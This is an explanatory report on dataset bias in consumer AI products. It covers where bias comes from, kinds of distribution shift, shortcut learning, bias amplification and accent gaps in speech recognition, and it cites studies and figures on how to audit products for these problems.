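# Dataset bias in consumer AI products: how it affects behaviour, and how to audit and test for it

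## What dataset bias, robustness and predictability mean

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the data an AI system learns from and the people, conditions or correct answers in actual use. It matters in consumer products because many now learn their behaviour from examples, including cameras that detect faces, speakers that turn speech into commands, cars that detect pedestrians, and chatbots. A speaker trained mostly on recordings of adults in quiet rooms may do poorly in a kitchen full of children, and the maker's own tests may not reveal the problem.

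Robustness is how well a product's performance holds up when users or conditions differ from those in the training data. Predictability is how accurately the maker can say before release where, how and how often the product will fail. A product can have either quality without the other.

### How a model learns from examples

Programmers write ordinary software as instructions. A machine-learning model is instead a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model produces an output for an example during training, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. In an image model, the early layers learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without anyone specifying what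 a face looks like.

The examples are the training data. Many products also need a label for each example, which is the answer the model should give. For a smile detector, the input x is the photo and the label y is "smiling" or "not smiling". Training looks for a function f that minimises the average penalty for wrong answers over the training examples, written E[J(f(x), y)] in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). A kind of photo that makes up one training example in a thousand counts for only about a thousandth of this average, so a model can get that kind badly wrong with almost no effect on the average.

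Chatbots go through more training stages. Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Many developers also collect human judgements of the model's answers and turn them into a reward signal, a score used to train the model to give high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Each stage uses different data, so each can introduce its own bias.

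To find out whether training worked, developers use a held-out test, which scores the model on examples set aside from training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The test can detect that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not a fault that runs through the whole collection, because the test examples came from the same place as the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) cites a long record, mostly from medicine and language processing, of models that scored well on held-out data and then got worse in new settings. One reason is that the test average understates the errors users will see if those errors cluster in kinds of input that are rare in the test set but common in use.

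### Where dataset bias comes from

The most familiar source of dataset bias is the choice of what data to collect and from whom. Suresh and Guttag point out that data gathered through smartphone apps under-represent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own smartphones. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photos that researchers have long used to train image models. About 45% of its photos came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photos from Pakistan or India than in photos from North America and Western Europe. A photo app that used such a model to sort wedding pictures would have the same weakness. Image collections like this differ so much that a model can learn to identify which one a photo came from.

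Text has the same problem, though its size is harder to state. Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web underlie many of the datasets used to train chatbots, acknowledges that English is over-represented in its collection. The extent depends on what the collection is compared with. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages. The first counts sites and the second counts pages, and a single site can hold pages in several languages. For an auditor, the comparison that matters is with the people who will use a given chatbot, and neither figure describes them.

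Measurement can also introduce bias. For example, a fitness watch that counts steps from the swing of the wrist will undercount steps for people who push a pram or lean on a walking frame, and a model that estimates fitness from those counts will rate them as less active than they are. Suresh and Guttag distinguish this from purely random error, which they say averages out given enough data. More data does not remove an error that affects one group more than others.

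Labels can also be skewed against one group, and adding more examples from that group doesn't help if the new labels are skewed too. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds photos of women until there are as many as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that learned from human ratings of job candidates and scores women too low. He also adds more women, but the model doesn't improve, because the new ratings contain the same prejudice as the old ones. Similarly, if the people who rated the training photos for a phone's best-shot feature had preferred lighter skin, adding more photos of people with darker skin, rated the same way, wouldn't fix it.

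Some records exist only because of past decisions by people or companies. A lending app, for example, can learn whether a customer repays only if someone approved a loan for that customer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) explain that it is hard to fix because lenders may never have approved some kinds of applicant. The model then has no outcomes for those applicants and has to extrapolate from people unlike them.

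Developers also discard most of the data they gather from the web, often with an automatic filter that is trained on examples of good writing and scores each page for quality. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters trained on Wikipedia and the web page collection OpenWebText favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Another common procedure identifies each page's language and then compares the page with Wikipedia in that language. In practice, this removes minority dialects and languages with little text online. When someone writes to a chatbot in such a dialect, the developer may have collected text in that dialect and then deleted it.

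The last source of bias is data collected after release, which the product itself can affect. Developers analyse user feedback and often fine-tune the model further to fix the problems they find. Suppose a smart speaker recognises one accent poorly, and people with that accent stop using it. The next batch of recordings will include fewer of them, and the next version may recognise their speech even less well.

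### Two meanings of "bias"

In everyday speech, calling something biased means calling it unfair, but statisticians use the word more narrowly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) attribute much of the confusion about bias to these two uses and propose a neutral definition, under which bias is any "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as the true share of a population, or moral. An international technical standard, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), defines bias even more broadly, as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Under this definition, a spam filter is biased because it treats spam differently from other email, as it is designed to do.

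Mitchell and colleagues' division between statistical and societal bias is more useful for an auditor. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Societal bias is present when the data are representative and accurate but record social arrangements that people have reason to object to. Dataset bias is a kind of statistical bias, and it can occur without anyone being prejudiced. NIST, the US standards agency, says the same of AI bias generally in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

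A mismatch can exist without unfair treatment. A doorbell camera trained only on daytime footage will miss visitors at night, but it may miss people from every group equally often.

An image search for "CEO" is the reverse case. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, so a search engine that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. It could still reinforce a stereotype, and Suresh and Guttag report that Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Whether the original results also count as dataset bias depends on what the correct answer is. The data were fine if the search should mirror today's executives, but they differ from the correct answers if the maker decides that it should show a wider range of people. That decision is a value judgement and can't be settled by counting executives.

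A training dataset can represent a product's users accurately and still contain too few examples of a small group for the model to work as well for them. This can happen when a group makes up 5% of both the users and the training data. An audit that only compared those proportions would pass the dataset, so auditors also measure results separately for each subgroup, meaning a set of users or conditions such as speakers with one accent or photos taken in poor light. Separate legal tests apply to claims about bias.

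### Kinds of distribution shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a given input and answer turn up together in the training data, and Q(x, y) the probability that they turn up together in use. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. A biased dataset produces one on the first day of sale. A good dataset can end up with one later, when the world changes. Each distribution splits in two ways,

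P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

where P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor moves.

Covariate shift occurs when only the inputs change, so that Q(x) differs from P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The doorbell camera at night is an example, because the pictures are darker but a person in them is still a person. *CaDrift* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the weather does not alter what counts as a car.

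Label shift is a change in how common each label is. Q(y) differs from P(y), but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, suppose that one in ten of a spam filter's training messages was spam, and that a certain phrase was four times as likely to appear in a spam message as in a legitimate one. A message with the phrase then had a 31% chance of being spam. If spam grows to half of all mail and nothing else changes, the same message has an 80% chance. A filter that blocks anything above 50% but still uses the old spam rate will let it through.

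In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). A shopping assistant that learned from American orders will take "chips" to mean crisps, but a customer in Britain probably wants hot fried potatoes. Faulty labels also make these two conditional distributions differ, because the training data pair inputs with answers that were never right.

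Finally, the proportions of subgroups can change while each subgroup stays the same. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, treats this as a separate kind of shift. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser has a rate of 5% for one accent and 20% for another, its average is 6.5% on a test where nine-tenths of the speech has the first accent. In a city where the two accents are equally common, the average is 12.5%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst, does not depend on these proportions and can be much lower than the average. In Mehta's tests on celebrity portraits, a model with ordinary training identified hair colour correctly 95.6% of the time on average, but only 47.2% of the time for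 the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Gender acted as a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use.

Real products seldom face only one of these changes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the pure covariate and pure label shift assumptions as too simple for common tasks, and it studies the two shifts in combination. Unlabelled recordings from a new market can show that the inputs differ, but not whether the right answers have changed. Ulichney and Coston's method assumes that the right answers have not changed, and they say that unlabelled data cannot test this assumption directly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard measure of a change in P(y | x) is ill-defined when training and use share no inputs. For example, a maker with no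 night-time footage in its training data has nothing to compare night-time inputs with.

### Robustness and predictability

NIST, following an international standard, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal conditions, capping the result at 1. A voice assistant that gets 90% of commands right in a quiet room and 72% with the television on scores 0.8. An assistant that gets 50% right in both conditions scores 1, so the ratio means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

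Predictability is how well someone can tell beforehand how a system will perform. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, so a buyer who saw only that figure could not tell them apart. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, so someone who knows the route or the weather can predict fairly well how a trip will go. For two of the others, the failures follow no simple pattern in either condition.

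The same work defines unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster from a chosen class can achieve when predicting how well the system will do in each case. The number therefore depends on the forecaster's information and methods as well as on the system, and failures that look random may become predictable once someone measures the right condition. Some unpredictability may be irreducible. If a product succeeds 70% of the time purely by chance, even the best forecast has an average squared error of 0.21. A product that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside performance.

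A face-unlock feature that stops working below a certain light level is not robust to darkness, but it is predictable. Its maker can publish the limit and have the phone require a passcode below it. A second feature might fail for one user in fifty at every light level, with nothing to distinguish those users from the rest. Its average success rate is high and does not change with the light, but its maker cannot tell any particular customer whether it will work. For a door lock or a car, the first feature may well be safer to sell.

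Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness and predictability do not always go together. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Most coped almost perfectly when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but simple rewording of the instructions still caused problems for many of them. The researchers also asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores don't show which tasks it failed. On GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, confidence scores had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest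 models they had become worse. On a set of customer-service tasks, they had generally improved.

The study covered only two sets of tasks and a small sample of the changed conditions that a product encounters. It also measured predictability using the agent's own confidence after a task, but a maker deciding whether to release a product needs a forecast before any customer has used it. For chatbots, one way to get such a forecast is deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how it will behave in use.

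## How a bias in the data becomes behaviour in the product

### Small groups and average error

Training minimises average error, so it can settle on a rule that works badly for a small group. Suppose a voice assistant learns from recordings of two accents, with accent B making up 5% of the data, and can learn only one of two rules for turning sound into commands. Rule 1 gets 98% of commands right for accent A and 70% for accent B, while rule 2 gets 96% and 94%. Training would favour rule 1 because it gets 96.6% of all commands right, compared with 95.9% for rule 2.

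| | Accent A | Accent B | Average with 5% B | Average with 30% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 98% | 70% | 96.6% | 89.6% |
| Rule 2 | 96% | 94% | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Training picks rule 1, because its average on the training mix is 0.7 points higher. A held-out test has the same mix, so it ranks the rules the same way. But if 30% of customers have accent B, rule 2 would average almost six points higher.

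Switching from rule 1 to rule 2 lowers the score on accent A by 2 points and raises it on accent B by 24. Rule 2 therefore has the higher average once B makes up more than 2/26 of the data, or about 7.7%. In this simplified case, raising B's share from 5% to 8% would change the result for everyone with accent B.

A real network can learn far more than two rules, and a large one can often fit both accents in training. It may still do badly with new speakers of accent B, because with so few examples it can memorise each recording without learning what they have in common. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) cites research that found a small subset of a model's units was responsible for its fit to unusual minority examples. A low training error on a small group is therefore weak evidence that the product will work for that group. Ordinary training does not correct this, though some training methods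 protect the group with the worst results.

### Shortcuts

Suppose a doorbell camera has to tell couriers from other visitors. In the training footage, a delivery van is visible behind 95% of the couriers and only 5% of the other visitors. A model that uses only the van to classify visitors is 95% accurate, both in training and on a held-out test, while a model that uses only uniforms and parcels is 90% accurate. On a street where a van is parked outside half the time, regardless of who is at the door, the first model's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 90%.

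Giving the model both cues would not help in this example. Suppose half the visitors are couriers, each cue gives only a yes or a no, and the cues' errors are independent. When the cues disagree, the van cue is correct 68% of the time. The most accurate policy on the training data is therefore to always follow the van cue, which gives the same answers as ignoring the visitor.

Most real cues are less clear-cut, so networks tend to mix them. Researchers often test for this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which the water or land background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training examples. Mehta reports that a network with ordinary training classified 97.2% of photos correctly on average, but only 62.3% for the worst combination of bird and background. A network that used only the background would have got every mismatched photo wrong, so this one was evidently using the bird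 as well, but not enough.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by location.

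The network could have sorted the training pictures correctly by at least three features: shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on pictures with the same layout could not show which one it had learned to use. The model's design also mattered, because a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have used location in this way.

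Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an experiment on a standard collection of face photos. Researchers cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch of blank background from the corner of each photo and trained a network on the patches alone. The network identified the person 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. The patches probably carried traces of how each photo was taken. The problem is worst in photos taken under controlled conditions, so a phone maker that records each volunteer in a single studio session should expect it.

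Language models learn shortcuts too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on whether the two sentences shared words. By that rule, "the teacher thanked the parent" would follow from "the parent thanked the teacher".

### Why models learn the simpler cue

In the doorbell example the van was the more accurate cue, but networks also rely on a simple cue when a complex one is just as accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other half showed a car or a truck. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. Every network the researchers trained used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle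 photo did not change the answers, and larger networks behaved the same way. The 2026 work also reports finding networks that do use the photos, so the preference for the simple cue is strong but not universal.

According to research cited in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, which cue a network uses depends on how reliably the cue indicates the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, typically learn simple relations between inputs before complex ones.

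Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a theory that makes numerical predictions. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. Leaving out a constant, the cost of a rule p is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. A shortcut has a low L. If the proper rule has a lower D, it becomes cheaper overall once

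N > (L(proper) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(proper)).

For instance, if the proper rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit per example, the learner should switch from the shortcut to the proper rule at 100,000 examples, when the savings equal the extra description length.

The theory also shows when more data will not help. In the doorbell example, the van is a simpler and more accurate cue than the visitor's appearance, so more footage of the same kind would not make the learner switch. Footage from streets where vans and couriers do not appear together would make the van a less accurate cue, and the learner would then switch to the visitor's appearance.

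More training data can even lead a model to rely on the wrong cue. An unreliable cue may be complicated but very accurate on the training data, such as the background details that reveal which home a video came from. With a moderate amount of data, the model uses the proper cue because the extra accuracy doesn't justify learning the complicated one. With more data it does, and the model uses the unreliable cue instead.

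Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than five. The images also carried a colour and a watermark that correlated with the answer to varying degrees. As the amount of training data grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory in a setting where the researchers built every cue and kept the cues separate. The theory does not yet cover photos of real homes, which contain many overlapping, partly reliable cues.

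*When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes that a more unbalanced dataset can sometimes produce a better model. Once a network has fully learned a shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the remaining error comes from the exceptions. In a capable model, these exceptions can be enough to teach the proper feature.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested whether image models rely on shape or texture by giving a photo of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ranked "Indian elephant" first, with a probability of 63.9%. The same kind of network learned to go by shape when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, so the preference for texture came at least partly from the data.

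In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what this experiment measured. They point out that the elephant texture also filled the background, which made it the stronger signal, and that it still contained some contours. The human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy.

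A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when the researchers smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a fine grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with more recent methods kept 62%, so much of the weakness came from the training rather than the type of network. All these figures are for easy images, since the researchers mostly chose photos that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence.

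The first experiment shows which cue a model follows when two conflict, and the second shows how much its performance drops when one is missing. Phone photos lose fine texture to blur and noise reduction far more often than they show one animal with another's texture, so the second experiment is closer to what users will encounter.

### Amplification

A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. If women appear in two-thirds of the training photos of people cooking, and a new photo shows only a pair of hands and a pan, the most accurate guess is "woman". A model that makes this guess for every unclear photo labels all of them "woman", compared with two-thirds of the photos in the training data.

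*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured bias amplification in a model that names the activity in a photo and who is doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's answers on new images. Cooking was an extreme case. Averaged over activities, the share of the gender more common in the training images rose by 5 percentage points, and only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification. Where one gender had more than 70% of the training images, the average rise was 7.2 points.

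Errors widen a gap between groups only when the wrong high scores and wrong low scores within a group don't cancel out. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, shows this with a formula. For any group, the share of essays the model scores high equals the share that deserve a high score, plus the share it wrongly scores high, minus the share it wrongly scores low. Suppose 60% of native speakers' essays and 40% of learners' essays in a language-learning app deserve a high score. The app wrongly scores 3% of native speakers' essays high and 3% low, so 60% still come out high. It wrongly scores 2% of learners' essays high and 10% low, so only 32% come out high, and the gap grows from 20 points to 28.

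Image generators also amplify imbalances in their training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, cites a system that drew women for about 10% of "engineer" prompts, although women made up 25% of the training set. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, says no known training method lets a developer get a particular share in the output just by putting that share in the training data. It also cites evidence that amplification occurs mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to identify. In chatbots, later training with a reward signal can reduce an imbalance or add a new one.

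The proportions in a dataset are only a rough guide to the proportions in the product's behaviour, so an auditor also needs to count what appears in the outputs.

### Rare concepts and unusual combinations

Web data contain vast numbers of photos of dogs and very few of most other things. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by comparing the performance of 34 models with how often 4,029 concepts, such as objects, scenes and activities, appeared in five web datasets. Ten of the models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and which many chatbots have used to process images. The other 24 were image generators.

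Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count,

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples).

The largest CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs averaged 58.9% accuracy on concepts with up to ten training examples and 76.7% on those with 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy rose by about six percentage points for every tenfold increase in examples. At that rate, a concept with 100 examples would need 900 more to gain six points, and another 9,000 to gain the next six. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

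Rare things may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. The rarest concepts in the study included the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which most people would struggle to identify. But the pattern still held when the 50 million training images most similar to the test images were removed, and in a separate check using entirely synthetic training data. The counts are also imperfect. The largest model scored 60.4% on concepts with no recorded examples, slightly better than on those with a few, perhaps because the search had missed some examples.

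A model can also fail to recognise common objects when they appear in unusual combinations. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured how much more or less often two words shared a caption than they would by chance, using log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]. They then generated 200,000 images of different object pairs and tested whether CLIP could name one of the objects. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. The image generator may have drawn unusual pairs badly, which would inflate the gap, but Qu and Xie also found a 10-point gap when they pasted small pictures of objects into real photos.

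The effect carried over to LLaVA, a chatbot model built on CLIP. When a question mentioned things that often appear together, LLaVA tended to answer "yes" whether or not that was correct. Someone who asks such an assistant whether there is a knife beside the fork may be told "yes" because knives and forks often appear together, even if the image shows no knife.

Text shows a similar pattern. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models are much worse at handling the grammar and meaning of rare words than of frequent ones. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), models were worse at recognising emotions with less common names, such as contempt and helplessness. That study took its word frequencies from books rather than the models' training data, so it is only indirect evidence of a link between word frequency in training data and performance.

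### Tests on recent models

Models newer than CLIP and ResNet-50 still answer according to what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on altered pictures of familiar things. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a fifth leg to a dog, then asked the models to count. All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. About three-quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the originals. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings had prompted the usual answer.

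*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with 16 newer models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, using 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as ears, wheels or legs. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, while the models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Of the models' errors, 77% gave the usual count, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors over many numbers.

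Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. A product maker who chose a model by its score on normal pictures would have picked Sonnet 5, even though some smaller open-weight models did better on altered ones.

The models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the researchers had removed a part, compared with 22–36% when they had added one. Three-legged dogs, unlike five-legged ones, exist outside such tests, so an app that describes photos to blind people could tell a user that an injured dog has four legs.

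Warning the models that some images had been altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. The main test ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, although people use many current products with it on. In the four models where the researchers switched it on, accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The average was higher than in the 2025 study, but this does not prove progress because the pictures and questions were different.

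### Whether larger models and datasets remove the problem

Scale helps with rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues compared models' accuracy on ImageNet with their accuracy on 290 of the rarest concepts. Among models trained on the same two billion image-caption pairs, the smallest scored 66.6% on ImageNet and 41.8% on the rare concepts, while the largest scored 80.1% and 63.5%, which narrowed the gap from 24.8 points to 16.6. In *CounterCount*, larger models usually did better on altered pictures than smaller models in the same family, though one family was an exception. *LongTail-Swap* found that models of the same size did better on rare words when their training text grew from 10 million to 100 million words.

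Qu and Xie found that the gap for unusual pairs of objects was only slightly smaller in the largest CLIP model they tested (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points).

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on shortcuts. It evaluates 194 public CLIP-type models on three tests. The first measures ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The second measures worst-group accuracy on hair colour in celebrity portraits, where gender is again the misleading cue. The third, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures with two misleading cues at once, such as a country car like a jeep on a city street next to a traffic light. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the larger model or dataset always did better and 0 means size made no consistent difference.

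| | ImageNet accuracy | Portraits, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tend to differ in other ways too, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, and scored 4.2 points lower on average. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83% and 85% had worst-group scores on UrbanCars of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

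The choice of data seems to matter more than the size of the model. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers credit the whole difference to filtering, but these averages don't justify that because they cover different kinds of model. When the researchers compared models of the same type, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets still did better. None of the 194 models had more than 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind today's chatbots.

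Some tests on newer types of model also find larger versions doing worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 vision-language models from four families and found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse on one category of question than a smaller one from the same family. With so many comparisons, some of these reversals will be due to chance. But 13 categories showed the effect in more than one family, which is harder to explain by chance.

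These results fit the theory of Marty and colleagues. More data helps when it contains cases where a shortcut fails, but Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that very large datasets still contain many shortcuts. A larger model can pick up more cues from an image, including more misleading ones. A maker that switches its product to a larger model therefore has to measure performance on each subgroup again, even if average performance has improved.

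## Deciding which users and conditions to check

An auditor can only measure the subgroups that someone has thought of. The first task is therefore to list the users, places, devices and conditions that the product has to handle, and to decide which of them need separate results. For a smart speaker sold in the United States and Britain, a first draft might look like this:

| | What the speaker must handle | Results to measure separately |
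|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults, children and older people, including those who learned English as a second language | Each age band and each common accent |
| Places | Kitchens, living rooms, flats on busy roads | Quiet room, television on, several people talking |
| Devices | The new model and older ones that will get the same software | Each microphone design |
| Tasks | Timers, music, shopping, questions about health | Each task |

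Sales figures and customer interviews can supply much of this, but they leave out people who tried an earlier product and gave up. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites research finding that about 76% of people who find voice assistants too much trouble never go back to them. The people who stay may also change how they talk. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in four American communities, and most said that they constantly had to adjust when using voice technology, by repeating themselves, over-pronouncing words or switching to a more standard way of speaking. Recordings of current customers can therefore make a product seem to work better than it does for people who speak naturally.

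Audits of products and models already in use can reveal failures that the makers' own tests missed. The list of users and conditions to check should also say how people will use the output, because a wrong word matters more in a job interview, a reading test or a medical record than in a request for a song. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), companies use speech recognition to score job interviews, schools use it for reading tests, and doctors use it to take notes during appointments.

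### Speech recognition

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Those systems are now old, and many people expected larger models and datasets to close such gaps.

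Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, checked whether this had happened for accents. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 by eight organisations, including several versions of OpenAI's Whisper and Google's Chirp 3. They used eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations. For each set, they calculated the difference in average word error rate between the accent with the highest rate and a standard accent. The standard accent was mainstream American English in seven sets and southern British English in the eighth.

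The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for people with a Vietnamese accent reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over the period on only two of the eight sets. One contained recordings of students at Iowa State University, and even the system that did best with Vietnamese accents had a 10-point gap on that set. The other contained British and Irish accents, but the gap there widened again with each of the four newest systems, and the last one's gap was back at the average for the whole period.

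With only 16 systems, a rank correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so a slow improvement on the other six sets is still possible. But the results show that a newer system is not always at least as good for every accent. On one set of short sentences, the word error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper released before it. MMS was designed to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers acknowledged that Whisper beat it on some standard tests.

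A model with a good average score can still fail for some speakers. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen led a public ranking with an error rate of about 5%, but it transcribed one Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". The first version of Whisper, released three years earlier, transcribed the sentence correctly.

Metzger and colleagues also measured the typical size of these setbacks by averaging the increase in word error rate across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. On the same short sentences, the average setback was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream American speakers. The minority accent had the larger average setback in all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

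The researchers' explanation is that developers rarely test for accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations described in the 16 systems' technical reports used data that took accents into account. All the standard tests include mainstream American English, so a developer would notice if a new system got worse at it, but might miss the same drop for Nkore speakers. This explanation is plausible, but the systems also differ in size, purpose and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

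The study also makes the gaps look larger than most speakers would experience, because it compares the standard accent with the accent that has the highest error rate in each set. In the only set of unscripted speech, the American standard is a single recording that one of the researchers made. A product maker can learn more from the error rates for its own customers' accents than from the study's gaps.

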